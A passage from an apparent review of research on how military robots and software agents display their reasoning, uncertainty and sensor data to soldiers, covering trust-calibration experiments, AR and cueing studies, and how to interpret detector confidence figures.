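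Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. An increase in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend showing ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, and training users to read them. A squad leader can, for example, compare a range of arrival times directly with the time a helicopter is due. Chen and colleagues are wary of one design that packed five kinds of evidence about risk into a single icon, because users would have to memorise too many combinations of colours and panels.

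A robot that loses its radio link cannot send any explanation. For this case, Chen and colleagues describe a display that marks where contact ended, where the robot was heading, and where its program will take it now, so the operator knows where to look for it.

### Understanding a robot squad member

The Army first tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for infantry soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. The students watched the robot's icon move along a fixed path on a map and answered questions about it. The first group saw only the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw zones that would hinder or help the robot, such as rough ground. The third group saw all of this,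 plus the robot's prediction of how much of each resource would be left at the end and how certain the information about each zone was.

The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four questions used to compare them. A combined statistical test found a difference in the pattern of answers, but follow-up comparisons found no difference on any single question. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the first group scored 31 per cent and the second 86. However, the first group had never seen the zones that explained the fall, so the gap is weak evidence for any particular display.

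The trust results were also mixed. On a questionnaire the students filled in before and after the task, trust rose only in the middle group, from 57.2 to 60.7 out of 77. The difference between the groups' changes in trust was barely significant (η² = .14, or about 14 per cent of the variation). A second questionnaire, designed to measure trust in robots, showed no such difference.

Later experiments gave people more to do. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) used a similar set-up. Both used the same four kinds of display, which showed the robot's actions only; actions and reasons; actions, reasons and predictions; or all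 three plus uncertainty. The display showed uncertainty with faded blocks. One solid red block and one faded block meant that the robot would certainly use a little of a resource and might use a moderate amount.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports the effect sizes for this design. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when they saw its predictions as well as its actions and reasons. These effects were modest, with η² between .06 and .07. Trust was also highest with predictions (η² = .10). Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the displays. The 2016 and 2017 papers are so alike in design and results that it is safer not to count them as two independent confirmations.

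It makes sense that predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons, because a reason such as "saving time" is more informative to a soldier who can also see that the robot predicts it will arrive ten minutes early with half its battery used. But these experiments tested whether people understood the robot, and a person can understand a robot without noticing when it is wrong.

### Catching a wrong recommendation

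The IMPACT project, which developed an interface for directing many uncrewed vehicles, tested this. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), college students defended a base with a mix of vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information that the student had, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

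Each student used three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara's review reports the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection, which can be used to calculate the share of correct decisions.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
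|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students who saw the plan alone did only slightly better than the 63 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. With the fullest display, over-reliance fell from 45 per cent to 19 per cent and under-reliance from 24 per cent to 11 per cent. This is calibration in the strict sense, because the students got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

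The display worked in the experiment partly because the students had information that the agent lacked, so they could compare its reasons with what they knew and find what was missing. It also helped that the facts in the agent's explanations were always accurate, even when its recommendations were wrong. A robot with mud on its camera may give a false reason for a bad decision, and an operator who cannot see the track cannot check that reason.

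A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, which the 2018 review describes, separated predictions from uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. The extra seconds are probably acceptable when a soldier is choosing a plan for a base, but may not be when a vehicle has stopped in a breach.

#### RoboLeader's reasons

The same idea gave less consistent results with RoboLeader, the Army's route-planning agent for teams of robots. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people from a university participant pool (average age 21) guide a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles. RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes to each person, six of them wrong. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third received the recommendation,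 the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

People who received the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who received none, but adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit. The group that received only the reason also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than the group that also saw the age of the report, so choosing among the three messages by trust alone would have favored one of the worse ones.

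A soldier who reads that a fog report is an hour old still has to work out whether the fog has lifted, while also watching for threats. The display in the IMPACT experiment instead named what was uncertain. For the load carrier, "stream bed may be soft" is probably better than "image three hours old" because it gives the conclusion that the operator would otherwise have to draw.

In a second experiment, participants could also see what was happening on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference overall, and the results depended more on the person. People who rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better than others when they received reasons. An explanation may only repeat evidence that operators can already see.

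### After the robot makes a mistake

The last Autonomous Squad Member experiment introduced a robot that made mistakes. In Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), participants watched a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course while also looking for targets. The experiment varied whether the robot was reliable and how much of its reasoning it showed. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted them and responded incorrectly.

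After seeing the robot make an error, participants rated it as less reliable and expected it to be less reliable in future, even when it made no more mistakes. These ratings recovered slowly, but participants' confidence in their own judgement of the robot stayed low for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less and found it less likeable, intelligent and safe. Showing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent these effects, and raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information. Neither the robot's errors nor the amount of reasoning it showed affected participants' workload, situation awareness or the number of targets they found.

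The experiment made a narrower comparison than the headline suggests, because it did not test a robot that gave no explanation. The robot always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic. Oddly, the laboratory's account compares people who saw an error with people who never did, whereas the paper describes a design in which every participant experienced every condition.

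#### What this means for calibration

Trust can fall after an error and still be well calibrated. A robot that has just taken cover from an attack that wasn't happening is less reliable than it seemed, so observers should lower their estimate of its reliability. It is also reasonable for trust to recover slowly over a run of correct actions. The experiment can't show under-reliance either, because the participants only observed and had no decisions to accept or reject.

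The lasting loss of confidence is a bigger problem for the SAT model. If the underlying logic had shown people why the robot erred, they should have been able to predict when it would err again, trust it less in those situations and feel surer of their judgement in others. Instead, they became less certain of how good the robot was, whichever version of its reasoning they saw.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that transparency calibrates trust. In the IMPACT experiment and one of the RoboLeader experiments, giving reasons helped people reject a wrong recommendation before acting on it. But the results from Wright and colleagues do not support the idea that extra reasoning keeps people's overall view of a robot steady or accurate once they have seen it fail. A unit should expect an error to damage trust however well the robot explains itself, and should plan to repair that trust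 (see "Responding to robot errors and preventing over-reliance").

### When the robot changes the plan

Kox and colleagues tested a situation almost identical to the load carrier's. Their 82 participants, mostly university students, followed a virtual four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, counting suspected bombs on the way. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. During the mission itself, it suddenly turned off the planned route. It did so silently for half of the participants, while the other half heard a computer voice say, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up."

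Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness four times during the mission on a scale from one to seven. After the turn, trust fell among participants who had heard no explanation and held steady among those who had, whose ratings right after the turn were 1.2 points higher. Ratings over the whole mission averaged 5.1 with explanations and 4.3 without (η² = .18). Reported workload and the accuracy of the bomb counts did not differ.

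Kox and colleagues also varied how the mission ended. Half of the participants learned that the shortcut had saved two minutes. The others learned that the riverbed had not fully dried out, that quicksand blocked the way, and that they had missed the helicopter. At the end, trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, twice the 0.8-point difference that remained between explained and unexplained turns. Failure reduced trust by about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself, although the researchers had expected an explanation to limit the loss.

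Kox and colleagues conclude that explanations protect trust when a robot does something unexpected, and their data support that. This does not show that the trust was calibrated, because an explanation that people cannot check reassures them about bad decisions as well as good ones. In the missions that failed, the explanation was partly false, because the river had not dried up enough to cross. Before they learned the outcome, people who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally whether it was leading them to the supplies or into quicksand. They could not tell the difference, since the river was out of sight when the robot turned and the message mentioned no uncertainty.

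The study has other limits. The silent robot had no voice, so some of the effect may come from hearing speech. Participants also had to follow the robot, so the study measured trust but not reliance. Soldiers could have stopped, asked the operator or sent someone ahead to look at the river.

The talking robot also gave regular updates in training, such as that it was approaching the bridge. These did not affect trust, which is useful for designers who want to keep messages short. Participants had already watched a video of the route, so they learned nothing new from the updates. The explanation mattered only once the robot left the plan.

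### What the robot needs to know about the soldiers

The load carrier prioritized arriving on time over saving battery power. If the squad will need the battery power that night, the operator should be able to tell the robot. In the experiments so far, nearly all the information went from the machine to the person. Two-way transparency means that the robot also has information about the soldiers' goals, tasks and condition, and shows them what it has concluded.

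Bhaskara describes a framework by Joseph Lyons that divides this information into two parts. The first covers teamwork, including who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may currently do alone. The second covers the state of the people, such as whether they are tired, distressed or overloaded. A robot that detected an overloaded operator might raise an alert, hold back minor messages or suggest taking over more of the task.

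In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the SAT model so that a person can correct the robot at each level by changing its goal, questioning its reasoning or supplying a better prediction. For instance, if an agent shows that its plan satisfies three constraints, an operator who has read a recent intelligence report might tell it to ignore one. IMPACT's interface already let trained military operators revise such constraints. The Autonomous Squad Member's display also showed the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing.

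Displaying what the robot infers about the squad's activity could prevent serious mistakes. Suppose the squad drops to the ground because someone has heard a drone, and the robot misclassifies this as a rest stop. If the screen reads "squad resting", the operator can correct the error before the robot drives on into the open. Without that message, the soldiers would learn of the error only from what the robot did next.

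Soldiers' goals and roles are easier to convey to a robot than their workload, because soldiers can enter them before the mission and change them with a tap or a short order. Signs of workload such as heart rate are ambiguous, and a robot that misread them might take over at a bad moment. It seems wiser to start with a "busy" button that soldiers can press than with software that guesses. The 2018 review offers arguments for two-way transparency but no experiment that tested its benefits, so the case for it is much less developed than the case for showing the robot's reasons.

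#### Explanations in ordinary language

In 2018, a chat box was one proposed way for operators to talk back to a planning agent, but it would have required either extensive operator training or software that understood ordinary language very well. Large language models have largely removed that obstacle. A soldier could ask the load carrier why it didn't wait for someone to move the tree and get an answer to that question instead of a fixed message.

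Kox and colleagues see such dialogue as a way to help people understand a robot's decisions more deeply, and cite a study in which adding a language model to a robot increased people's trust in it. But a language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the route planner's choice. Designers can reduce this risk by having the model describe only what the planner has recorded, such as the obstacle it detected and the priority it applied, and answer "not known" to anything else. Testers can then compare its answers with the planner's log. Soldiers under fire will have little time for conversation, so dialogue seems better suited to planning and to the after-action review.

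### How much to show, to whom and when

Explanations on the screen take time to read, but they can also save the operator time working out what happened. If they add ten seconds to the attention each robot needs, the operator in the earlier fan-out example can direct about three robots instead of four. If a good explanation saves 15 seconds, the number rises above four. A unit can find out whether an explanation saves time overall by timing operators with and without it.

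Before the mission, the operator and squad leader have time to go through the robot's priorities, its possible routes and the conditions under which it may leave the plan. Kox and colleagues recommend either agreeing on these conditions in advance or having the robot ask permission before it departs from the plan. Asking makes sense when a wrong turn would be hard to undo, for example when the new route leads out of radio range, but it would waste time for a minor detour, such as one around a puddle.

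While the robot follows the plan, a map showing its position and next move is probably enough. When it leaves the plan, different people need different parts of the explanation. The soldiers next to it need to know only where it is going, so they can follow or get out of the way. The operator needs the reason and the main uncertainty, in a form that can be checked against the terrain. The platoon leader, who may be several hundred metres away, mostly needs the new arrival time. This division is a judgement based on the experiments, none of which tested a display on a whole squad.

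The order of information also matters. The 2018 review cites a flight-planning experiment in which 36 per cent of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. If there is time, an operator choosing between routes could look at the map before seeing the robot's recommendation. If there isn't, the display should at least show the reason together with the recommendation.

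The full record becomes useful after the mission, including the underlying logic that helped observers so little during a task. At the review, the squad can find out whether the tree was there.

A trainer can test the display in the same way before anyone depends on it. The robot leaves the track ten times because of a real obstacle and ten times because of one the trainer has invented. Each time, the operator, who can see the track, decides whether to let the robot continue. An operator who stops it only for the invented obstacles is using the reason on the screen, while one who lets it continue all 20 times would have done just as well without seeing a reason.

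## Showing soldiers what the robot has sensed and mapped

An operator standing on the track can check the robot's reason by looking for the fallen tree. But soldiers mostly send a robot ahead because they can't see the area themselves. They then depend on the robot's sensors and software, a radio link and a display to learn about a street or a stairwell, and each of these changes the information.

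### From the sensor to the soldier

Suppose a scout robot stops at the end of a village street, and its camera shows a dark shape behind a low wall 200 metres away. The squad could receive this observation in any of five forms.

| Form | What the squad receives | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | A picture of the street | Detail that a person can interpret | Everything outside the frame, and often the distance |
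| Detected object | A box around the shape | A place to look | Anything the software failed to detect |
| Label with confidence | "Person, 80%" | A meaning and a measure of doubt | What else the shape could be, and what the person is doing |
| Position on a map | An icon behind the wall | Where the person is in relation to the squad | The picture, and usually the position error |
| Alert | A buzz or a flashing icon | Urgency | Almost everything else |

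A squad leader who gets only the buzz has to rely on every earlier step being correct. Tapping the icon to open the picture lets the leader check for mistakes, such as a tarpaulin identified as a person.

An icon on the soldier's map looks more exact than it is, because its position combines estimates of the robot's location and the object's location relative to the robot. If the robot's compass is wrong by two degrees, an object 200 metres away appears about seven metres to one side. If the robot's own position is also wrong by five metres, the combined error is typically about nine metres (the square root of 7² + 5²). The error is larger if the software has to estimate distance from a single camera. In a village, a nine-metre error can place a person's icon on the neighbouring house. Two robots watching the same person from opposite ends of a street may produce two icons, leading the squad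 to prepare for two people.

The observation also goes out of date. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nine metres in a little over six seconds, after which the age of the report matters more than the position error. After 30 seconds, the person could be 42 metres from the icon. A display could draw a circle around the icon that grows with time for people and vehicles but not for walls. In the RoboLeader experiment described earlier, telling participants the age of a report cancelled the benefit of giving them a reason, which is an argument for using the display to show how far someone or something could have moved.

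When the radio link breaks, the whole map stops updating. Defense News reported that the US Army jammed its own equipment at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2024, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. If the map keeps showing the last known positions in the same bright colours after the link fails, soldiers cannot tell that they are out of date.

### Continuous video and snapshots

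Continuous video loses the least detail because it leaves the interpretation to a person, but it is also the most demanding format. Brewer, Guyton and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Camera Perspective and Image Throughput on Human Trust*, point out that continuous video from several robots strains the radio link, drains batteries and overloads the people watching. It also keeps soldiers looking at a screen when they should be watching the street.

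Brewer and colleagues planned to compare continuous video with still pictures, which take less data to send, in a study of about 40 West Point cadets. The cadets would watch recordings of two missions by the four-legged robot Spot. In one, the robot crept through woods towards a building, and in the other it entered a building with two non-combatants inside. Each cadet would see one mission as continuous video and the other as a still picture that changed every two seconds. One group would see footage from a camera at the front of the robot, and the other would see footage from a camera mounted above and behind it.

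The researchers expected continuous video and the view from behind to produce the most trust and the best answers about the mission. They also expected snapshots to be good enough when the radio link was weak or the team had several robots. They scheduled the experiment for early 2022, but its results do not seem to have been published.

In the paper's pilot study, nine people rated stills that changed every one, two or three seconds, and found the two-second version easiest to view and understand. Two seconds is a plausible choice because, at Spot's 30 frames a second, it keeps one frame in 60, and an earlier study of ordinary video found that people could follow the content from one frame in 64. But nine people's preferences are weak evidence, and following the content of a video is easier than noticing a threat.

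Snapshots are better suited to showing terrain, obstacles and parked vehicles than to showing people. Spot's top speed is 1.6 metres a second, so it can move more than three metres between pictures, and a person can cross a doorway in under two seconds without appearing in any of them. Software on the robot could examine every frame and send a short clip whenever something moves, but the squad would then depend on the software to detect the movement.

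The best camera position probably depends on the task too. A view from behind shows the robot's own body, which helps an operator free a trapped leg. Brewer and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which this kind of view improved some aspects of remote driving. A squad waiting to go up the stairs, however, needs to see what is in front of the robot. A view that made cadets trust the robot more without improving their answers would be the worse display.

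### Reports in text, pictures and speech

A robot can also send separate reports, as a human scout does. *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 Army Research Laboratory experiment on how often soldiers want such reports and in what form. Twenty-nine soldiers from the officer candidate school at Fort Benning took part. Each soldier saw a simulated Middle Eastern street as if walking along it, and clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians. Meanwhile, a robot followed a separate route that the soldier could not see.

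The soldiers could ask the robot for a report at any time. A picture report showed the robot's camera view with boxes around the threats, while a text report gave the number of threats and non-threats. From time to time the simulation stopped, and the soldiers had to say whether their own surroundings and the robot's were safe.

#### How often

The soldiers asked for a report every 12.4 seconds on average, but this is a poor guide to how often a robot should report. The robot had new information only every ten seconds, so the soldiers were asking almost as often as was useful. The task also encouraged frequent requests, because three unsafe reports in a row meant that the robot's whole route was unsafe, and a soldier who stopped asking could miss the third.

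Soldiers asked for the fewest reports when their workload was highest. When 60 people a minute appeared on the soldier's own street, soldiers asked for an average of 9.2 reports per route, or about one every 15 seconds, compared with 12.9 at 30 people a minute and 11.7 at 15. Individual soldiers differed widely, with standard deviations of seven to ten reports. Barber and colleagues conclude that a fixed reporting interval may not be ideal and that the robot should take account of what the soldier is doing.

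Soldiers who ask less often when they are busy may need less information, or they may have no time to ask for it. The experiment does not show which. A robot that copied the soldiers' behaviour would report less often when the street was most crowded, which is sensible for routine reports but dangerous for warnings. It would be safer for the robot to delay only routine reports when soldiers are busy.

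Soldiers who asked the robot for more reports were better at judging whether their own route was safe (a correlation of .56). The reports contained nothing about that route, so they can't have helped directly. Barber and colleagues suspect that the soldiers who asked most often were more engaged in the whole task.

#### Which format

Of the 29 soldiers, 17 asked for text more often and 12 asked for pictures more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-two kept to their favourite format on most routes, but 25 used both at least once. Some who preferred text said it was quicker because the robot had already counted the threats. The safety rules all depended on counts, so the task favoured text. A picture would have been more useful if the soldiers had needed to know whether an armed man was a guard or was trying to surrender.

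In another part of the experiment, the robot sent soldiers a picture from its own camera and an aerial image, and asked which way to go around an obstacle or which building to watch. Soldiers chose the right route 72 per cent of the time when long arrows traced each option to its end, but only 55 per cent of the time when short arrows showed just the initial direction. The long arrows showed where the robot would end up and what it would meet on the way, but they took slightly more mental effort.

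Soldiers chose the correct building 57 per cent of the time when the display drew plain boxes around the candidates, but 45 per cent of the time when it also greyed out the rest of the camera picture and added detail to the aerial image. Barber and colleagues think the greying removed context that helped soldiers recognise the building. Yet soldiers rated the greyed version slightly easier to use, at 81 points out of 100 against 78, so a unit that chose its display by asking soldiers which one they liked would have picked the one that led to more mistakes.

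The simulation paused whenever the robot asked for help, so the experiment didn't measure how much answering distracted soldiers from their own street. It also didn't test spoken reports. Barber and colleagues cite a 1999 field study in which soldiers had better situation awareness with a visual display than with an auditory one and found the information easier to recall. Soldiers can listen to a spoken report while watching their surroundings, but if they miss it under gunfire, they can't look back at it. Speech seems best for short warnings, with the details shown on the screen.

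### Shared maps and augmented reality

A shared map combines the reports of every robot. At the Fort Irwin exercise, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff carried a phone with a new version of the Tactical Assault Kit, an app that shows the positions of soldiers, robots and enemies in real time. With such a map, the operator doesn't have to radio in a description of everything the robots find. But a mistaken icon reaches everyone at once, and when several people act on it, others may think those people have confirmed it. It would help to draw an icon differently once a person has checked the image it is based on.

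Soldiers have to look down to read a phone, but an augmented reality (AR) display draws information over their view of the world, for example by placing a marker over a wall to show that someone is behind it. In an early demonstration, *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control* (2019), people wearing a headset directed a robot with hand gestures and watched its map grow as it explored. They succeeded in all six trials in each of three environments. The headset could also mark objects the robot had found, but in the paper's example a person had added the marker by hand, so the demonstration tested the display without the errors a real robot would make in detecting objects.

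#### Showing what has changed

The Army Research Laboratory's *Army robo-teammate can detect, share 3-D changes in real-time* (2020) describes a system that makes fewer assumptions about what matters. A small robot patrols an area and builds a three-dimensional model of it with lidar, which measures using laser pulses. On each patrol, it compares the new measurements with earlier ones, and any difference appears immediately in a soldier's AR glasses. The robot can therefore alert the soldier to a new object by the roadside without having to recognise it as a bomb.

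It makes sense for software to find changes and for a person to interpret them. Software can quickly compare thousands of measurements, while a person is better at judging whether a new mound of earth is a threat or a farmer's work. The researchers tested the system outside the laboratory with lidars of different quality, and people could interpret even the changes that the cheaper sensors detected. They concluded that lighter and cheaper sensors may be good enough, depending on the size of the changes a unit expects.

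The laboratory's account does not report how many changes the system missed or falsely detected, and a busy street changes constantly. Christopher Reardon, who worked on the system, planned to let soldiers tell the robot which changes were natural, which were errors and which were the enemy's work. Reardon and Gregory (2022) later used several user studies to examine what helps or hinders people's understanding of changes displayed this way.

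#### A comparison with a phone

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing people the same information, whereas many AR studies compare people who have extra information with people who have none. Thirty civilians, averaging about 26 years old, carried out a mock search-and-rescue mission in a cluttered room. A four-legged robot explored ahead and marked the tables where the participants should work. Half of the participants had a map on a phone. The others wore AR glasses that showed a small map, arrows on the floor and a red ball above the robot that stayed visible through obstacles.

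The researchers stopped the task three times, blanked the display, and asked the participant about the robot and the surroundings. The surroundings contained a surprise each time: a remote-controlled car crossing the participant's path, an obstacle at head height, and a person walking in.

At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with AR glasses knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 with phones. This was the clearest benefit of AR. The glasses did not help people understand what the robot was doing or predict where it would go next, and they brought no improvement on any question about the surroundings. The result for the robot's position is slightly uncertain, because it was one of three such questions and narrowly misses the stricter threshold that statisticians use for three tests. But an analysis of all the answers together also found that AR helped people perceive the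 robot.

Eye tracking suggests why the glasses did not make people more aware of their surroundings. The share of glances that people gave to the small map in the glasses was about 30 percentage points lower than the share that the other group gave to the phone. But they used the freed attention to look at the arrows and markers rather than the room. They agreed less strongly that the display had distracted them. They also felt slightly more confident of noticing unexpected changes, although that difference may be chance, and they did not notice more of them. If the same happens on patrol, soldiers with AR glasses may look at the graphics while believing they are watching the street.

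With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect on awareness of the surroundings. The phone group also wore a headset so that the researchers could track their eyes, and this may have made the phone less convenient than usual. Other conditions made both displays easier to use. A researcher steered the robot on a fixed schedule, and the system kept realigning its map with the room, whereas a soldier outdoors would have to cope with markers that drift.

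### How marking one object can hide another

A cue is a mark or signal that directs a person's attention, such as a box around a face or an arrow at the edge of a display. Cues help people find the marked objects faster. But people have limited attention, so a cue leaves them with less for the rest of the scene. Someone who has found the marked object may also feel that the search is over, or assume that the software would have marked anything else important.

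In the 1990s, researchers studied how marking targets on a helmet-mounted display affects what people notice. Participants searched terrain for military targets, some of which the display marked. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else. The marks helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the device. This distraction was weaker when the marks stayed fixed to the landscape than when they stayed in the middle of the display.

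Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, specialists using it detected the cancer in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for a second group working without it. These rates won't apply to soldiers, because a street, unlike an X-ray, keeps changing. But soldiers who use a robot's display are probably also more likely to miss what it fails to mark.

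Soldiers' overall score can rise even when they miss more of the objects that the software fails to mark. Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 hidden objects unaided. When the software marks 90 of the objects, they find 86 of those, but only three of the ten unmarked ones, compared with seven if they had worked unaided. Their total still rises from 70 to 89. If the enemy starts using a kind of bomb that the software was not trained to detect, all of those bombs will be unmarked. Trials should therefore report results for marked and unmarked objects separately, and include some objects that the software is certain to miss.

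#### When the mark is in the wrong place

A cue can also point to the wrong spot. Graybeal, an engineering psychologist at an Army research centre, tested this by having soldiers search scenes with no cues, perfect cues and cues that were off by various angles. The cues helped substantially, but spatial imprecision had negative effects. If the AR marker for the man behind the wall is seven metres to one side, a soldier may look at an empty window and dismiss the correct warning as false.

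A marker should be no more precise than the robot's information. If an object's position is uncertain by nine metres, soft shading across a stretch of wall shows its location more accurately than a sharp box. Softer highlights, and displays that show how certain the software is, may also leave soldiers more attention for the rest of the scene. However, a soldier may overlook a soft highlight, so designers could reserve sharp marks for objects that need immediate action.

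#### Signals through touch

Vibrating belts and vests can direct attention without covering anything in view. A buzz on the left hip means something is to the left. In experiments, people often respond to touch signals faster than to visual alerts, although comparisons of touch with sound have had mixed results. A belt with eight vibrating points can indicate direction only to the nearest 45 degrees, so a compass error of two degrees hardly matters. But the soldier still has to look for the object, and the buzz doesn't indicate what it is.

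*Effects of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Cues About Threat Location* (Glumm, Kehring and White, 2006) examined how all three kinds of signal affected both finding targets and attention to visual and spoken messages. This is a good model for testing any alert, because a signal that helps a soldier find a threat but makes them miss an order to stop may do more harm than good. A unit should also use few vibration patterns. Soldiers can learn "left", "right" and "stop" in minutes, but they are unlikely to remember 12 different buzzes under fire.

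### What soldiers say they want

Besides joysticks and emergency stops, soldiers who answered the Armaments Center's questionnaires wanted one platform for flying, aiming and firing, preferably compatible with the tactical map app they already use, according to Mezzacappa. They asked for visual displays, including full-screen head-up displays, and for controls that withstand rough use and bad weather. They also wanted the machine to show its status and not overload their senses.

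These wishes partly conflict. Putting everything on one platform saves a soldier from carrying three controllers, but it puts three sets of alerts on one screen. A full-screen head-up display lets soldiers keep their heads up, but the AR and helmet experiments suggest it may hold their attention on the graphics. One way to reconcile them is to keep a few status signals always visible, such as battery, radio link, who is in control and the age of the last picture, and to leave everything else one tap away.

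Soldiers also wanted information that no live display can provide. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that soldiers asked how a system tells friend from foe, how accurate it is and how often it had succeeded in similar missions. Those who would have to decide whether to use it wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions. Failing that, they preferred the word of soldiers who had done so, then tests by people with no stake in the outcome. A record of the system's performance would also help soldiers interpret its later alerts.

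Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that many answers were abstract speculation, and they recommend asking soldiers about specific functions after they have used a particular system. Barber and colleagues' results support that advice, since soldiers slightly preferred a display that led them to the wrong building more often.

#### Voice commands

In the West Point exercise, cadets gave Spot orders in ordinary speech, and a hidden researcher carried them out. The exercise showed that soldiers can find words for what they want from a robot, but it did not test whether software would have understood those words in a firefight. Its results therefore don't contradict the soldiers' doubts about voice commands in battle.

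Newer systems are meant to replace the hidden researcher. UMBC's *Dismounted Soldier-Robot Teaming and Threat Response with Multimodal AI* (2025) describes a field demonstration in which Spot followed a soldier and detected threats, such as a bunker, using an AI model that interprets images. The demonstration also used voice commands and an AR headset. Here the robot sent the soldier to investigate. The university's short description gives no error rates and does not mention noise, so it does not answer the soldiers' objection.

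Soldiers could reasonably use speech for orders where a mistake would do little harm and they have time to correct it, such as asking the robot to look behind a parked car. The robot can repeat the order back before it moves. An emergency stop should have a physical button, because a soldier is most likely to need it when there is a lot of shouting.

### What a confidence figure should mean

If a robot's display labels a shape behind a wall "Person, 80%", a squad leader will probably think there is an 80% chance that someone is there. The number can mean that, but often it is only an internal score that the software uses to rank its guesses. Soldiers can also mistake it for the detector's success rate in testing.

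Suppose a robot examines 1,000 views of a town, and 20 of them contain an object the squad is looking for. Its detector finds 90 per cent of those objects and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other views.

| | Object present | No object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 18 of the 20 objects (90 per cent). But it also raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 empty views, so only 18 of its 67 alerts (27 per cent) are correct. Empty views are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones. Showing "90%" next to each alert would mislead soldiers about how likely the alert is to be correct, even though the figure is an accurate detection rate.

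The same detector's alerts are right much more often where objects are common. If 200 of the 1,000 views contain an object, it gives 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alerts are right. A unit that tests a robot on a range full of targets will therefore overestimate how often the robot's alerts will be right on a quiet road.

The confidence shown with an alert should match how often such alerts are correct in similar conditions, so about 80 in 100 alerts marked 80 per cent should be real. Engineers can check this by grouping past alerts by their displayed confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. They have to repeat the check when the unit moves somewhere with fewer objects, or when the weather changes what the camera can see.

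False alerts also take up time. If the robot examines a new view every two seconds, 1,000 views take about 33 minutes, and 67 alerts in that time average one every 30 seconds. An operator who spends ten seconds checking each alert will spend a third of the mission on them, and most will be false. Lushenko found that service members trusted AI-enabled systems more when the systems produced few false positives, which makes sense given this workload.

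Checking each alert with a second sensor can make the alerts more reliable. If both sensors have the same error rates and make errors independently, about 16 true alerts and between two and three false ones remain after the check, so 87 per cent are right. However, the number of missed objects rises from two to about four. A second picture from the same camera would help much less, because the software will probably misread the same shadow again.

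#### How much confidence soldiers would require

In the Armaments Center's two small questionnaires on AI confidence, soldiers required a reported confidence of at least 60 per cent to act, and the averages were between 70 and 80 per cent. In free-text answers to the larger questionnaire on autonomous weapons, soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians.

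The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If an AI's confidence figures are accurate, a soldier who acts whenever it reports 75 per cent will be wrong about one time in four, far more often than the soldiers' demands in their own words would allow. Some may have read 75 per cent as "fairly sure" without working out the error rate it implies. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered.

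Even the lower requirement is demanding in the base-rate example. If the detector finds 18 real objects, at least 75 per cent of its alerts will be right only if it gives no more than six false alerts in 980 empty views. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, or to about 0.2 per cent for 90 per cent of alerts to be right. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss more of the real objects.

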